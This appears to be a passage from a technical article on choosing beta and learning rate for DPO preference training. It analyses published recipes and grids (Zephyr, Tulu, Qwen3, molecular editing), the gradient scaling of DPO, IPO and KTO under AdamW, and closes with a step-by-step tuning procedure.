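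Ivison and colleagues say the low learning rate is required for stable and effective training, but they report no DPO run at a higher rate. They experimented with the settings for QLoRA, a memory-saving form of adapter training, but only in the supervised stage.

### Did a lower learning rate make DPO work?

DPO appeared in May 2023, but Zephyr and Tulu 2 came out only that autumn. Lambert, who co-authored both papers, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* (late 2023) that much of DPO's breakthrough came from using a lower learning rate. He noted that 5 × 10⁻⁷ was low enough to confuse many practitioners, who were used to a default of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher.

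Lambert also explains why the Tulu 2 paper has no sweep. The team copied its settings directly from Zephyr, and the first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded. It took several weeks, and the team had no time for others. AlpacaEval win rates rose by five points in the first epoch and four in the second, but only marginally in the third. Lambert says they used the third epoch "for mostly vibes reasons".

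Zephyr's lower learning rate plausibly explains some of its improvement over earlier DPO attempts, but it can't explain all of it. Rafailov and colleagues' default rate was only twice Zephyr's, so anyone who had followed the original recipe was already close. It seems more likely that many people had carried over rates from supervised fine-tuning, where Zephyr used 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times its DPO rate. Zephyr also had a better base model than most earlier attempts and a new preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and Lambert suspected that something about the dataset helped too. No published run from that period changes only the learning rate, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

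In *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, a set of Hugging Face slides produced after Zephyr, Tunstall and Beeching suggest testing betas from 0.01 to 1.0 but give a single learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They describe this rate as about a hundred times smaller than the one for supervised fine-tuning. Someone who followed this advice literally would sweep only beta.

### What Tulu 3 searched

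Tulu 3's developers revisited both the loss and its settings. They trained an early supervised checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged the scores over a suite of benchmarks. Apart from some reinforcement learning runs, these were the results:

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
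| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Five of the six length-normalized runs each differ in only one setting from the sixth, which used β = 5, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three epochs. Raising beta to 15 added 2.3 points, cutting the learning rate fivefold added 2.7, and training for one epoch instead of three added 3.9. Under an Adam-type optimizer, all these changes should keep the model closer to the reference, so the simplest explanation is that the sixth run had moved too far from it.

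That would make the three settings partly interchangeable, but we can't tell from the table how they interact, because no run combines a high beta with one epoch, or a low learning rate with any beta other than 5. Someone who had only the four-beta sweep would have chosen β = 15, the highest value, and perhaps tried higher ones. The developers instead kept β = 5 and shortened the training.

The ranking of the losses also depends on these choices. With three epochs and β = 5, length-normalized DPO scored 1.8 points below standard DPO at the same learning rate. With one epoch, it scored 2.1 points above that same standard DPO run, which had trained for three epochs. The developers concluded that length-normalized DPO was best, but they tried six configurations of it and only one of standard DPO, which might also have improved with one epoch.

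For the 8-billion-parameter model, the final recipe kept β = 5, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one epoch, but used batches of 128 and a much larger dataset of 271,409 pairs. This took about 2,100 updates, close to the 2,000 needed for one epoch on 64,000 pairs in batches of 32, but each update used four times as many pairs.

The developers ran a separate learning-rate search for the 70-billion-parameter model, using two mixtures of preference data:

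| Learning rate | First mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.12 | – |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.06 | – |

The higher learning rate scored 1.6 points higher on the first mixture but 3.2 points lower on the final one, so the developers chose 2 × 10⁻⁷. Noise may explain some of this reversal. Three of the team's supervised 70-billion-parameter models, which differed only in their random seeds, had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6. If DPO runs vary as much, the difference on the first mixture could easily be due to chance. The table doesn't list beta, so it doesn't show whether a different beta would have changed the best learning rate.

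### Why a beta of 5 is not fifty times 0.1

Tulu 3's beta looks enormous next to Zephyr's, but length normalization puts it on a different scale. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) contrasts the summed log-probabilities of standard DPO, which depend on response length, with supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is typically an average over tokens. Length-normalized DPO brings the average into the preference loss. Its scaled margin is

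u = (β / |y_w|) · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − (β / |y_l|) · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

where |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. If both responses have L tokens, this simplifies to u = (β/L)Δ, so β/L has the same role as beta in standard DPO:

| Length of both responses | Equivalent standard beta when β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.1 |
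| 300 tokens | 0.017 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005 |

For a pair of 300-token responses, Tulu 3's beta is equivalent to about one-sixth of Zephyr's 0.1, so a scaled margin of 1 requires an unscaled margin of 60 instead of 10. The sweep from β = 2 to β = 15 covered equivalent betas of about 0.007 to 0.05. Matching β = 0.1 at this length would need a length-normalized beta of 30, twice the highest value in the search. The comparison with standard DPO therefore also compared different strengths of beta.

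If the two responses differ in length, no single β in standard DPO is equivalent to the β in the length-normalized loss. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400. With β = 5, the length-normalized loss multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by 0.025 and the rejected response's by 0.0125. Lowering the rejected response's total log-probability by 10 has the same effect on this loss as raising the preferred response's by 5.

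AdamW cancels the part of this scaling that is the same for every pair, but not the differences between pairs. Each token in a short response still influences the gradient more than a token in a long one, and pairs of long responses need larger margins before they saturate. Dividing a length-normalized beta by the average response length is therefore only a rough conversion, but it is enough to show that a beta of 5 is not an unusually strong constraint.

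### Three losses with one set of betas

In January 2024, Hugging Face compared DPO with KTO and identity preference optimization (IPO). It trained two chat models based on Mistral 7B, Zephyr's supervised checkpoint and OpenHermes 2.5, with each of the three losses at ten betas (0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1). The script that launched these sixty runs changed the loss and beta but not the learning rate.

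The best β for DPO depended on the starting model. Zephyr scored highest on MT-Bench at β = 0.01, the lowest value in the grid, so its true optimum may have been lower still or in the large gap between 0.01 and 0.1. OpenHermes did best at β = 0.6. Because both models were trained at the same single learning rate, the results don't show whether OpenHermes needed a stronger constraint or the learning rate was too high for it.

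A shared list of betas looks fair, but beta has different effects in the three losses. The IPO loss for one pair is

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

This loss is lowest when the margin reaches a target of 1/(2β), and it penalizes margins on either side of the target. Its derivative is

d loss / dΔ = 2Δ − 1/β

At the start of training Δ = 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −1/β for IPO and −β/2 for DPO. Raising beta therefore makes the initial gradient larger in DPO and smaller in IPO.

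For KTO, let r be a single response's log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), and let z be a reference point estimated from the KL divergence, which the optimizer treats as a constant. With equal weights on good and bad responses, the loss for a good response is

loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

d loss / dr = −β · σ(β(r − z)) · σ(−β(r − z))

Both r and z are zero at first, so the derivative starts at −β/4 for a good response. For a bad response, the signs inside the sigmoid are reversed and the derivative starts at +β/4. KTO's gradient is therefore multiplied by β, as DPO's is, but it fades differently. When β(r − z) is −3 for a good response, the model has moved strongly the wrong way, yet KTO's gradient has shrunk to 0.045β, while a DPO pair with a scaled margin of −3 has a gradient of 0.95β.

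The initial gradients at four of Hugging Face's betas, with IPO's target margin, are:

| β | DPO, per pair | KTO, per response | IPO, per pair | IPO target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1.1 | 0.56 |

From the lowest beta to the highest, DPO's initial gradient grows ninetyfold and IPO's shrinks by the same factor. At β = 0.01, IPO's initial gradient is 20,000 times as large as DPO's, so under unclipped SGD no single learning rate would suit both losses at that beta.

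IPO scales with beta in the opposite direction from DPO because of how its loss is written. Multiplying the IPO loss by β² gives (βΔ − ½)², which has the same minimum but an initial gradient of −β. With this version and SGD, a higher beta speeds up the start of training, as it does in DPO. Comparing IPO learning rates between two codebases therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

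Beta has a different meaning in the hinge loss, where it is the reciprocal of the margin, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. With β = 0.1, a pair stops contributing to the loss once its margin reaches 10, whereas IPO at the same beta has a target margin of 5 and pushes larger margins back down.

### What AdamW removes from the comparison

At the start of training on paired data, the gradients of all three losses point in the same direction and differ only by a constant factor. AdamW cancels constant factors, so if two runs started from the same model and drew the same first batch, their first steps would be almost identical whichever loss and beta they used.

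Gradient clipping can still affect DPO and IPO differently. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback log for Qwen3-4B, the batch average of ∇Δ had an initial length of about 178. At that size, the DPO gradient at β = 0.01 would be just below the common clipping limit of 1.0, while the IPO gradient would be nearly 200 times the limit even at β = 0.9. Clipping would therefore scale every early IPO batch gradient to the same length but leave the DPO gradients unchanged.

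The more important difference between DPO and IPO appears later in training, because their gradients shrink at different rates as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 5 has reached IPO's target and has no gradient, while DPO's gradient is still 76% of its initial size. AdamW can't remove this difference, because it comes from the shape of the losses rather than a constant multiplier.

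A correction to the experiment shows how much the target can matter. Hugging Face's first IPO implementation summed log-probabilities over tokens, and IPO did poorly. After consulting IPO's inventors, the team averaged the log-probabilities instead and repeated the runs. IPO then performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO. This change in ranking came from fixing the loss rather than from tuning the learning rate.

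For two responses of L tokens each, averaging over tokens raises IPO's target for the ordinary, summed margin from 1/(2β) to L/(2β). With 300 tokens and β = 0.1, the target rises from 5 to 1,500. The uncorrected loss, which sums over tokens, would have kept the model very close to the reference. The corrected loss, which averages, lets the model move much further and hardly restrains it at the lower betas. At a margin of 100, the corrected loss's gradient is still 93% of its initial value with β = 0.1 and 40% with β = 0.9.

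The grid of betas covered very different ranges of model movement for the three losses, even after the correction. The fixed learning rate could also affect the comparison. A high rate could favor a loss that slows down early, while a low rate could favor one that keeps moving the model, because the run may end before either loss has moved it too far. The same ranking at several learning rates would be much better evidence that one loss is generally preferable.

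### Comparisons that tune each method separately

A fairer comparison searches the settings of each loss separately. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) comes close to this. It compares DPO, SimPO and normalized versions of both on three models, with different betas for different losses:

| Loss | Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 |
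| SimPO | 0.3, 1, 3 | 0.3, 1, 3 |
| Normalized DPO | 0.3, 1, 3 | 0.3, 1, 3 |

The paper also searched SimPO's target margin, an extra coefficient in the normalized losses, and several learning rates for each model. Its hyperparameter tables list four rates for each model, apparently one for each loss. For Llama, they are 3 × 10⁻⁷ for two losses and 10⁻⁶ for the other two. For OLMo, they range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. If the search selected these rates, at least one loss on every model would probably have performed worse with a single shared rate.

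These searches allowed more configurations for SimPO than for DPO. At each learning rate, the DPO search had three betas, while the SimPO search had three betas and five target margins, or fifteen combinations if it covered all of them. Testing more configurations makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose every configuration were equally good and the scores varied only through independent random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of three runs would score about 0.85 points above the average and the best of fifteen about 1.7, so SimPO would appear nearly a point better. Evaluating the selected configurations again with new random seeds would remove this advantage.

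*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows a different imbalance in one test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It tried its own two variants at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, each for 52 and 104 updates. The baselines kept their method-specific settings and ran for 104 updates. Method-specific settings are better than using one beta for every loss, but the baselines did not get the same search over learning rate and training length.

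The paper presents these twelve configurations as a test of sensitivity and does not use them to choose a winner. This is sensible because the evaluation used only 224 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. Even the β-DPO baseline's 57.6% win rate against standard DPO has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 64%.

ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage, is one of several methods that originally had no beta to tune. In 2025, researchers added a scaling beta to losses of this kind to compare them directly with DPO. Methods with a separate supervised stage still did better than one-stage methods, so that difference was not due to a missing beta.

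There is good reason to expect that tuning each loss separately would change some rankings, but little direct evidence of how often it does. Showing a reversal requires results for the same losses under both shared and separately tuned settings. Tulu 3's table comes closest, because length-normalized DPO moved from below standard DPO to above it when the number of epochs changed. But the developers tuned only length-normalized DPO, so the reversal might disappear if standard DPO had the same search.

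### Copied settings as evidence

Many models use β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but not all of them arrived at these settings independently. Tulu 2 copied its settings from Zephyr, and the two projects shared a co-author and a preference dataset. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for these values than two independent searches would be.

Tulu 2 showed that the settings transferred from Mistral to Llama 2 and from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which makes them a reasonable starting point for other models, at least with similar data. Because Tulu 2 tested only one setting, it doesn't show how much room there was for improvement. Its largest model lost 17.8 points during DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss to mostly English training data, which is plausible. A higher beta or a lower learning rate might have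 preserved more of the model's multilingual ability, but perhaps also lowered its AlpacaEval score.

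## Grids that vary beta and the learning rate together

A sweep of beta alone can miss the best beta by a large factor, as an invented score surface shows. Let x be the log10 distance of the learning rate from its best value and y the same for beta, so x = 1 means a learning rate ten times too high. Suppose that

score = −(x + y)² − 0.1(x − y)²

The best score is 0, at x = y = 0. The score falls steeply when both settings are too high or both too low, but gently when one is too high and the other too low. Good scores therefore lie along a ridge where a higher learning rate is paired with a lower beta.

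If the learning rate is fixed ten times too high and only beta is swept, then x = 1 and the derivative with respect to y is −2(1 + y) + 0.2(1 − y), which is zero at y ≈ −0.82. The sweep's best beta is therefore about 6.6 times too low, and its score is −0.36. The overall best beta would have scored −1.1 at this learning rate, so the sweep correctly found a beta that compensates for the bad learning rate.

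Sweeping the learning rate next, at the new beta, raises the score only a little, to −0.24, and the best rate in that sweep is still 4.7 times too high. Each further sweep removes about a third of the remaining shortfall.

Swapping the two weights tilts the ridge the other way:

score = −0.1(x + y)² − (x − y)²

A learning rate ten times too high now makes the best beta appear 6.6 times too high. With equal weights there is no tilt, and sweeping beta and the learning rate separately finds the best setting. The first surface resembles SGD's rule of keeping ηβ constant, while the second tilts in the direction the distance argument suggests for AdamW. Neither argument can reliably predict the sign of the tilt, so experimenters have to measure it. They can do so directly by finding the best learning rate at two different betas. Hugging Face's sweep could not do this because it used a single learning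 rate.

### The largest joint grid

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test so far. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They first fine-tuned every model on the same supervised dataset, then trained it with standard DPO for one epoch on 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They used AdamW with no weight decay, a batch size of 128 and a clipping limit of 1.0. Each run took about 2,031 updates.

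All eight models shared a core grid of nine settings, with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The team extended the grid for each Qwen3 model, mostly towards lower learning rates for the larger ones. They ran every setting with a single training seed.

They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. In the four chat benchmarks, another language model judges the responses. The other seven test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following against fixed answers or rules. To combine the benchmarks, they standardized each one's scores across the grid and averaged the results.

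For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings in a 4 × 4 part of the grid differed by about 295 points in Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. With a gap that large, the better model should win about 84.5% of comparisons. The gap was larger than DPO's 176-point gain over the starting checkpoint, and the worst settings finished below that checkpoint.

The best observed settings for the Qwen3 models were:

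| Model size | All benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.02 |

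Across all benchmarks, β = 0.01 performed best at every model size, but it was the lowest beta in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower. The highest beta was 0.04, or 0.08 at 4B. The grid did not include the common default of 0.1, so these results can't show whether it would have performed worse, or by how much.

The winners are also less certain than they look in the table. When Mahadik and colleagues resampled the eleven benchmarks, the all-benchmark winner in the core grid stayed first in only 48% to 71% of cases, depending on model size. These figures don't include the variation a second training seed would add.

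### Does the best learning rate shift with beta?

For each model size, Mahadik and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the scores across beta and learning rate. They used it to estimate the best learning rate but drew no conclusion about whether that rate changes with beta. The 8B and 14B grids are the most useful for that question because they include all three betas at learning rates down to 4 × 10⁻⁷. At 4B, the team ran the two lowest rates only with β = 0.01, so the best chat setting at that size was not compared with higher betas at the same rate.

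Some evidence comes from their transfer tests, in which they took the best setting from one model or dataset and measured its regret on another. Regret is 0 for the best setting in the target grid and 1 for the worst. Put together, the tests give these regrets for the 8B model on the Dolci data:

| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | – |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 | – |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 | 1.00 |

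The missing cells are settings that were never the best elsewhere, so no transfer test covers them. The most important is the top-right cell, where β = 0.04 and the learning rate is 4 × 10⁻⁶. At β = 0.01, raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ worsens the result by 0.29. If the top-right regret is below 0.71, the same increase does more harm at β = 0.04, which suggests that the best learning rate falls as beta rises. If it is above 0.71, the best learning rate probably rises with beta.

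The table is evidence against scaling the learning rate in proportion to beta. The best rate at β = 0.01 was 1 × 10⁻⁶, even with the lower rates included. Proportional scaling would make 4 × 10⁻⁶ the best rate at β = 0.04, but that was the worst of the nine core settings. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to beta would instead put the best rate at β = 0.04 at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, below any rate the team tested at 8B.

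The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that quality depends only on distance from the reference model. Under AdamW, the run at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.01 should have moved furthest of the nine, and the run at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.04 the least. If scores rose with distance and then fell, one of those two would be the worst. But the worst was the run at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.04, which should fall between them. The 14B model had the same best and worst core settings. The mismatch might be due to seed noise or to beta's effect on how much weight each pair gets.

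The result was different again at 4B, where raising beta from 0.01 to 0.04 at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ lowered the regret only slightly, from 0.997 to 0.92.

These results don't settle whether the best learning rate rises, falls or stays the same as beta changes. Mahadik and colleagues have released the scores for every checkpoint, which allows a more direct check, but with one seed per setting, a small shift in the best rate would be hard to tell from noise.

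### A grid with a clearer pattern

A smaller experiment on molecules shows more clearly how the two settings trade off. In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit a molecule so that its properties improve while its structure stays similar. They ran three epochs of DPO with AdamW and LoRA, and tested all twelve combinations of four learning rates and three betas on five tasks.

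In the hardest task, the model had to improve four properties at once. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average similarity between the original and edited molecules:

| Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.0%, 0.27 | 72.6%, 0.32 | 72.2%, 0.34 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 74.4%, 0.35 | 66.4%, 0.39 | 64.6%, 0.39 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.2%, 0.47 | 54.4%, 0.48 | 53.6%, 0.48 |
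| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.2%, 0.49 | 52.6%, 0.49 | 51.2%, 0.49 |

The starting checkpoint had a success rate of 51.8% and a similarity of 0.52. Raising the learning rate moved the model further from the checkpoint's behavior, and raising beta kept it closer.

The effect of beta almost disappeared at the low learning rates. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the success rate by 9.8 points at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, but by only 2.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The rounding of the success rates implies a test set of about 500 molecules, so the 2.0-point drop is within sampling error. The algebra for AdamW predicts this weaker effect, because a low learning rate delays saturation. Under unclipped SGD, a fivefold increase in beta should have moved a barely trained model up to five times as far, but the similarity in the bottom row didn't change.

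Beta and the learning rate can partly replace each other. A learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with β = 0.5 gave nearly the same results as 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1. Across the five tasks, the success rates differed by at most 2.2 points and the similarities by at most 0.02. In this grid, then, a higher beta allows a higher learning rate, and a chemist who needs a particular level of similarity could use either combination.

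That is the tilt of the second invented surface, but beta had to rise fivefold to offset a doubling of the learning rate. If the relation were a power law, the matching learning rate would grow roughly as β^0.43. Over the fourfold range of betas in the Qwen3 core grid, it would change by a factor of only 1.8, which is less than one learning-rate step in that grid. The 8B results are compatible with a shift of this size but not with strict proportionality.

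The 0.43 figure comes from one pair of settings on one kind of task, so it is not a general constant for DPO. The trade between beta and the learning rate also fails at low learning rates, where beta has almost no effect. Xiong and colleagues had two competing goals, so their grid has a frontier rather than a single best cell. For success rate alone, the highest learning rate with the lowest beta was best.

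### Tuning the learning rate first

Many experimenters tune one setting and then the other. Feng and Yang (2026) did this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They swept the learning rate with beta fixed at 0.2, kept the best value (5 × 10⁻⁶), and then swept beta at that rate.

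Accuracy was 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. The range is 0.06 percentage points, or about 24 of the 40,430 questions in the development set. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and call the differences modest. The differences are too small to support an explanation, though they suggest that a larger β made the updates too aggressive.

Tuning the learning rate before beta could have caused trouble if scores had varied more across the settings. The chosen learning rate was the lowest in the sweep, so a lower one might have done better. If the best beta depends on the learning rate, a mistake there would also have affected the choice of beta. With three values of each setting, this kind of search covers five of the nine combinations. It never tests a change to both settings at once, so it can miss improvements that require changing them together.

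Tuning beta and the learning rate sequentially probably did not hurt the result here. The model already reached 89.87% before DPO, so neither setting could change much, and the preference pairs contained the same information as the labels. This does not make sequential tuning safe for a chat model, where there was a gap of hundreds of Elo points in the Qwen3 grid.

### Transfer across sizes and datasets

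The Qwen3 results are discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid most of a joint grid's compute by tuning on a small model and reusing the settings on a large one. The preferred learning rate fell overall as models grew, though it first rose between 0.6B and 1.7B. On chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine core settings agreed fairly well between the two smallest models (a rank correlation of 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between a model in one group and a model in the other was negative.

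The best setting at one model size can be a poor choice at another. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best core setting at 0.6B and 1.7B by the all-benchmark score, but it was almost the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, and fairly good at 8B. Choosing a source model closer in size to the target doesn't reliably prevent this, since the setting transferred worse from 1.7B to 4B than across the larger gap from 0.6B to 8B.

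Very small models have another problem as proxies. Mahadik and colleagues scored the chat responses with two judges. The judges' rankings of the core settings correlated at 0.90 or more for models of 1.7B and larger, but at −0.27 for the 0.6B model. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the 0.6B model's responses may have been too similar for the judges to distinguish.

Settings didn't transfer reliably between model families either. The core rankings of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models had a correlation of −0.40. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) similarly reports that, in a sweep of beta, Mistral-7B's capabilities shifted abruptly, LLaMA-2-7B changed only on some abilities, and Qwen-1.5-7B showed smooth trade-offs. A coarse set of betas could suit the Qwen model but miss the important range for Mistral.

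The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the core grid on UltraFeedback, starting from the same supervised checkpoints. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting moved from a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 to 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.04. Each dataset's best setting was the worst on the other dataset, with a regret of 1.00.

The runs also differed in length. UltraFeedback has fewer pairs, so its runs had about 469 updates instead of 2,031. Its winning learning rate was four times as high, so the product of peak rate and updates, which roughly limits how far AdamW can move the weights, was almost unchanged (0.0019 against 0.0020). Run length could therefore explain part of the shift in learning rate, although both winners are at the edge of the core grid and the near-match may be a coincidence. Run length doesn't readily explain why the winning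 beta also rose. A run on a random quarter of the Dolci pairs would separate the effect of run length from that of the data.

### Cheaper signals

Validation loss takes the least compute to measure, but it predicts benchmark results poorly. Across the five Qwen3 models, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark results was 0.10 for static benchmarks and 0.18 for chat. Picking the run with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and at 0.6B that run used the worst setting in the grid.

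Some of this was inevitable because DPO losses aren't comparable across betas, as Kruzhilov showed. But even when learning rates were compared only within each beta, the loss's correlation with the all-benchmark score ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. The share of training pairs with a positive margin predicted the score very well for the two smallest models but not for the others, where the correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.11.

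*The Viscosity of Logic* found a correlation of −0.91 between the preference margin and performance on logic in LLaMA-2-7B, so choosing the run with the largest margin would favor models that had lost reasoning ability.

Partial runs are far more useful than smaller models for choosing a setting. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run, the ranking of settings across all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that led at that point also finished first, while the setting copied from the 1.7B model finished nearly last. Mahadik and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative after 20% to 30% of training.

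They don't recommend a fixed cutoff, and one of their UltraFeedback runs shows why. For the 1.7B model, the correlation on chat benchmarks was only 0.08 after 96 updates, about 20% of the run, but 0.72 after 144. Judging beta from an early checkpoint also calls for more care than judging the learning rate, because under AdamW, beta's effect builds up only as pairs saturate, and most of it may come later.

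Training nine 8B runs to 30% and then finishing only the best three would take the compute of 4.8 full runs instead of nine. The study's fifteen 8B training runs took 1,578 H100 GPU hours, or about 105 each. The whole study used 11,849 hours, including 3,395 for evaluation.

In simulations based on the logged runs, none of the search algorithms that choose each new setting from earlier results beat random search when the budget covered about two full runs. With a budget of about sixteen full runs, one of them, conformalized quantile regression, beat random search under all four ways of interpolating between the measured settings.

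### A tuning procedure

For AdamW, this evidence supports searching a small grid of beta and learning rate values together on the target model and dataset. The numbers below are for full fine-tuning with the standard, summed loss.

1. Choose the evaluation before the settings. At 8B, the best learning rate was ten times higher for static benchmarks than for chat. Use several benchmarks of the kind that matter, and watch a few others for losses.

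2. Run three learning rates at each of two betas. Rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ with betas of 0.01 and 0.1 cover most published recipes. For adapters, start with rates about ten times higher. With plain SGD, make the rates at β = 0.01 ten times those at β = 0.1, so that the first steps match.

3. Start all six runs from the same supervised checkpoint. Don't continue a finished run with a new beta, because *The Viscosity of Logic* found that the damage from a high beta persisted after beta came back down.

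4. Give every run the learning-rate schedule of a full-length run, then pause at 30% and evaluate. Shortening the schedule would test a different recipe. Finish the best three, and make sure that both betas are among them.

5. Compare the best learning rate at the two betas. If it is the same, sweep beta alone at that rate. If it differs, test an intermediate beta with an intermediate rate. A tilt as weak as the one in the molecular grid would change the best rate by a factor of about 2.7 over this range, which is just under one step, so a tilt that doesn't show up here is probably too small to matter much.

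6. Extend the grid if the winner is at an edge. This applies to beta as well, since the Qwen3 winners kept landing on the lowest value.

7. Train the best two settings again with new seeds before choosing between them. Including these repeats, the search costs about six full runs before any extensions, or roughly 620 GPU-hours at the 8B study's rate.

8. Repeat the six short runs after a change of model, dataset or number of updates. The old winner is a sensible center for the new grid, but at 8B and 14B it would have been the worst choice on the other dataset.
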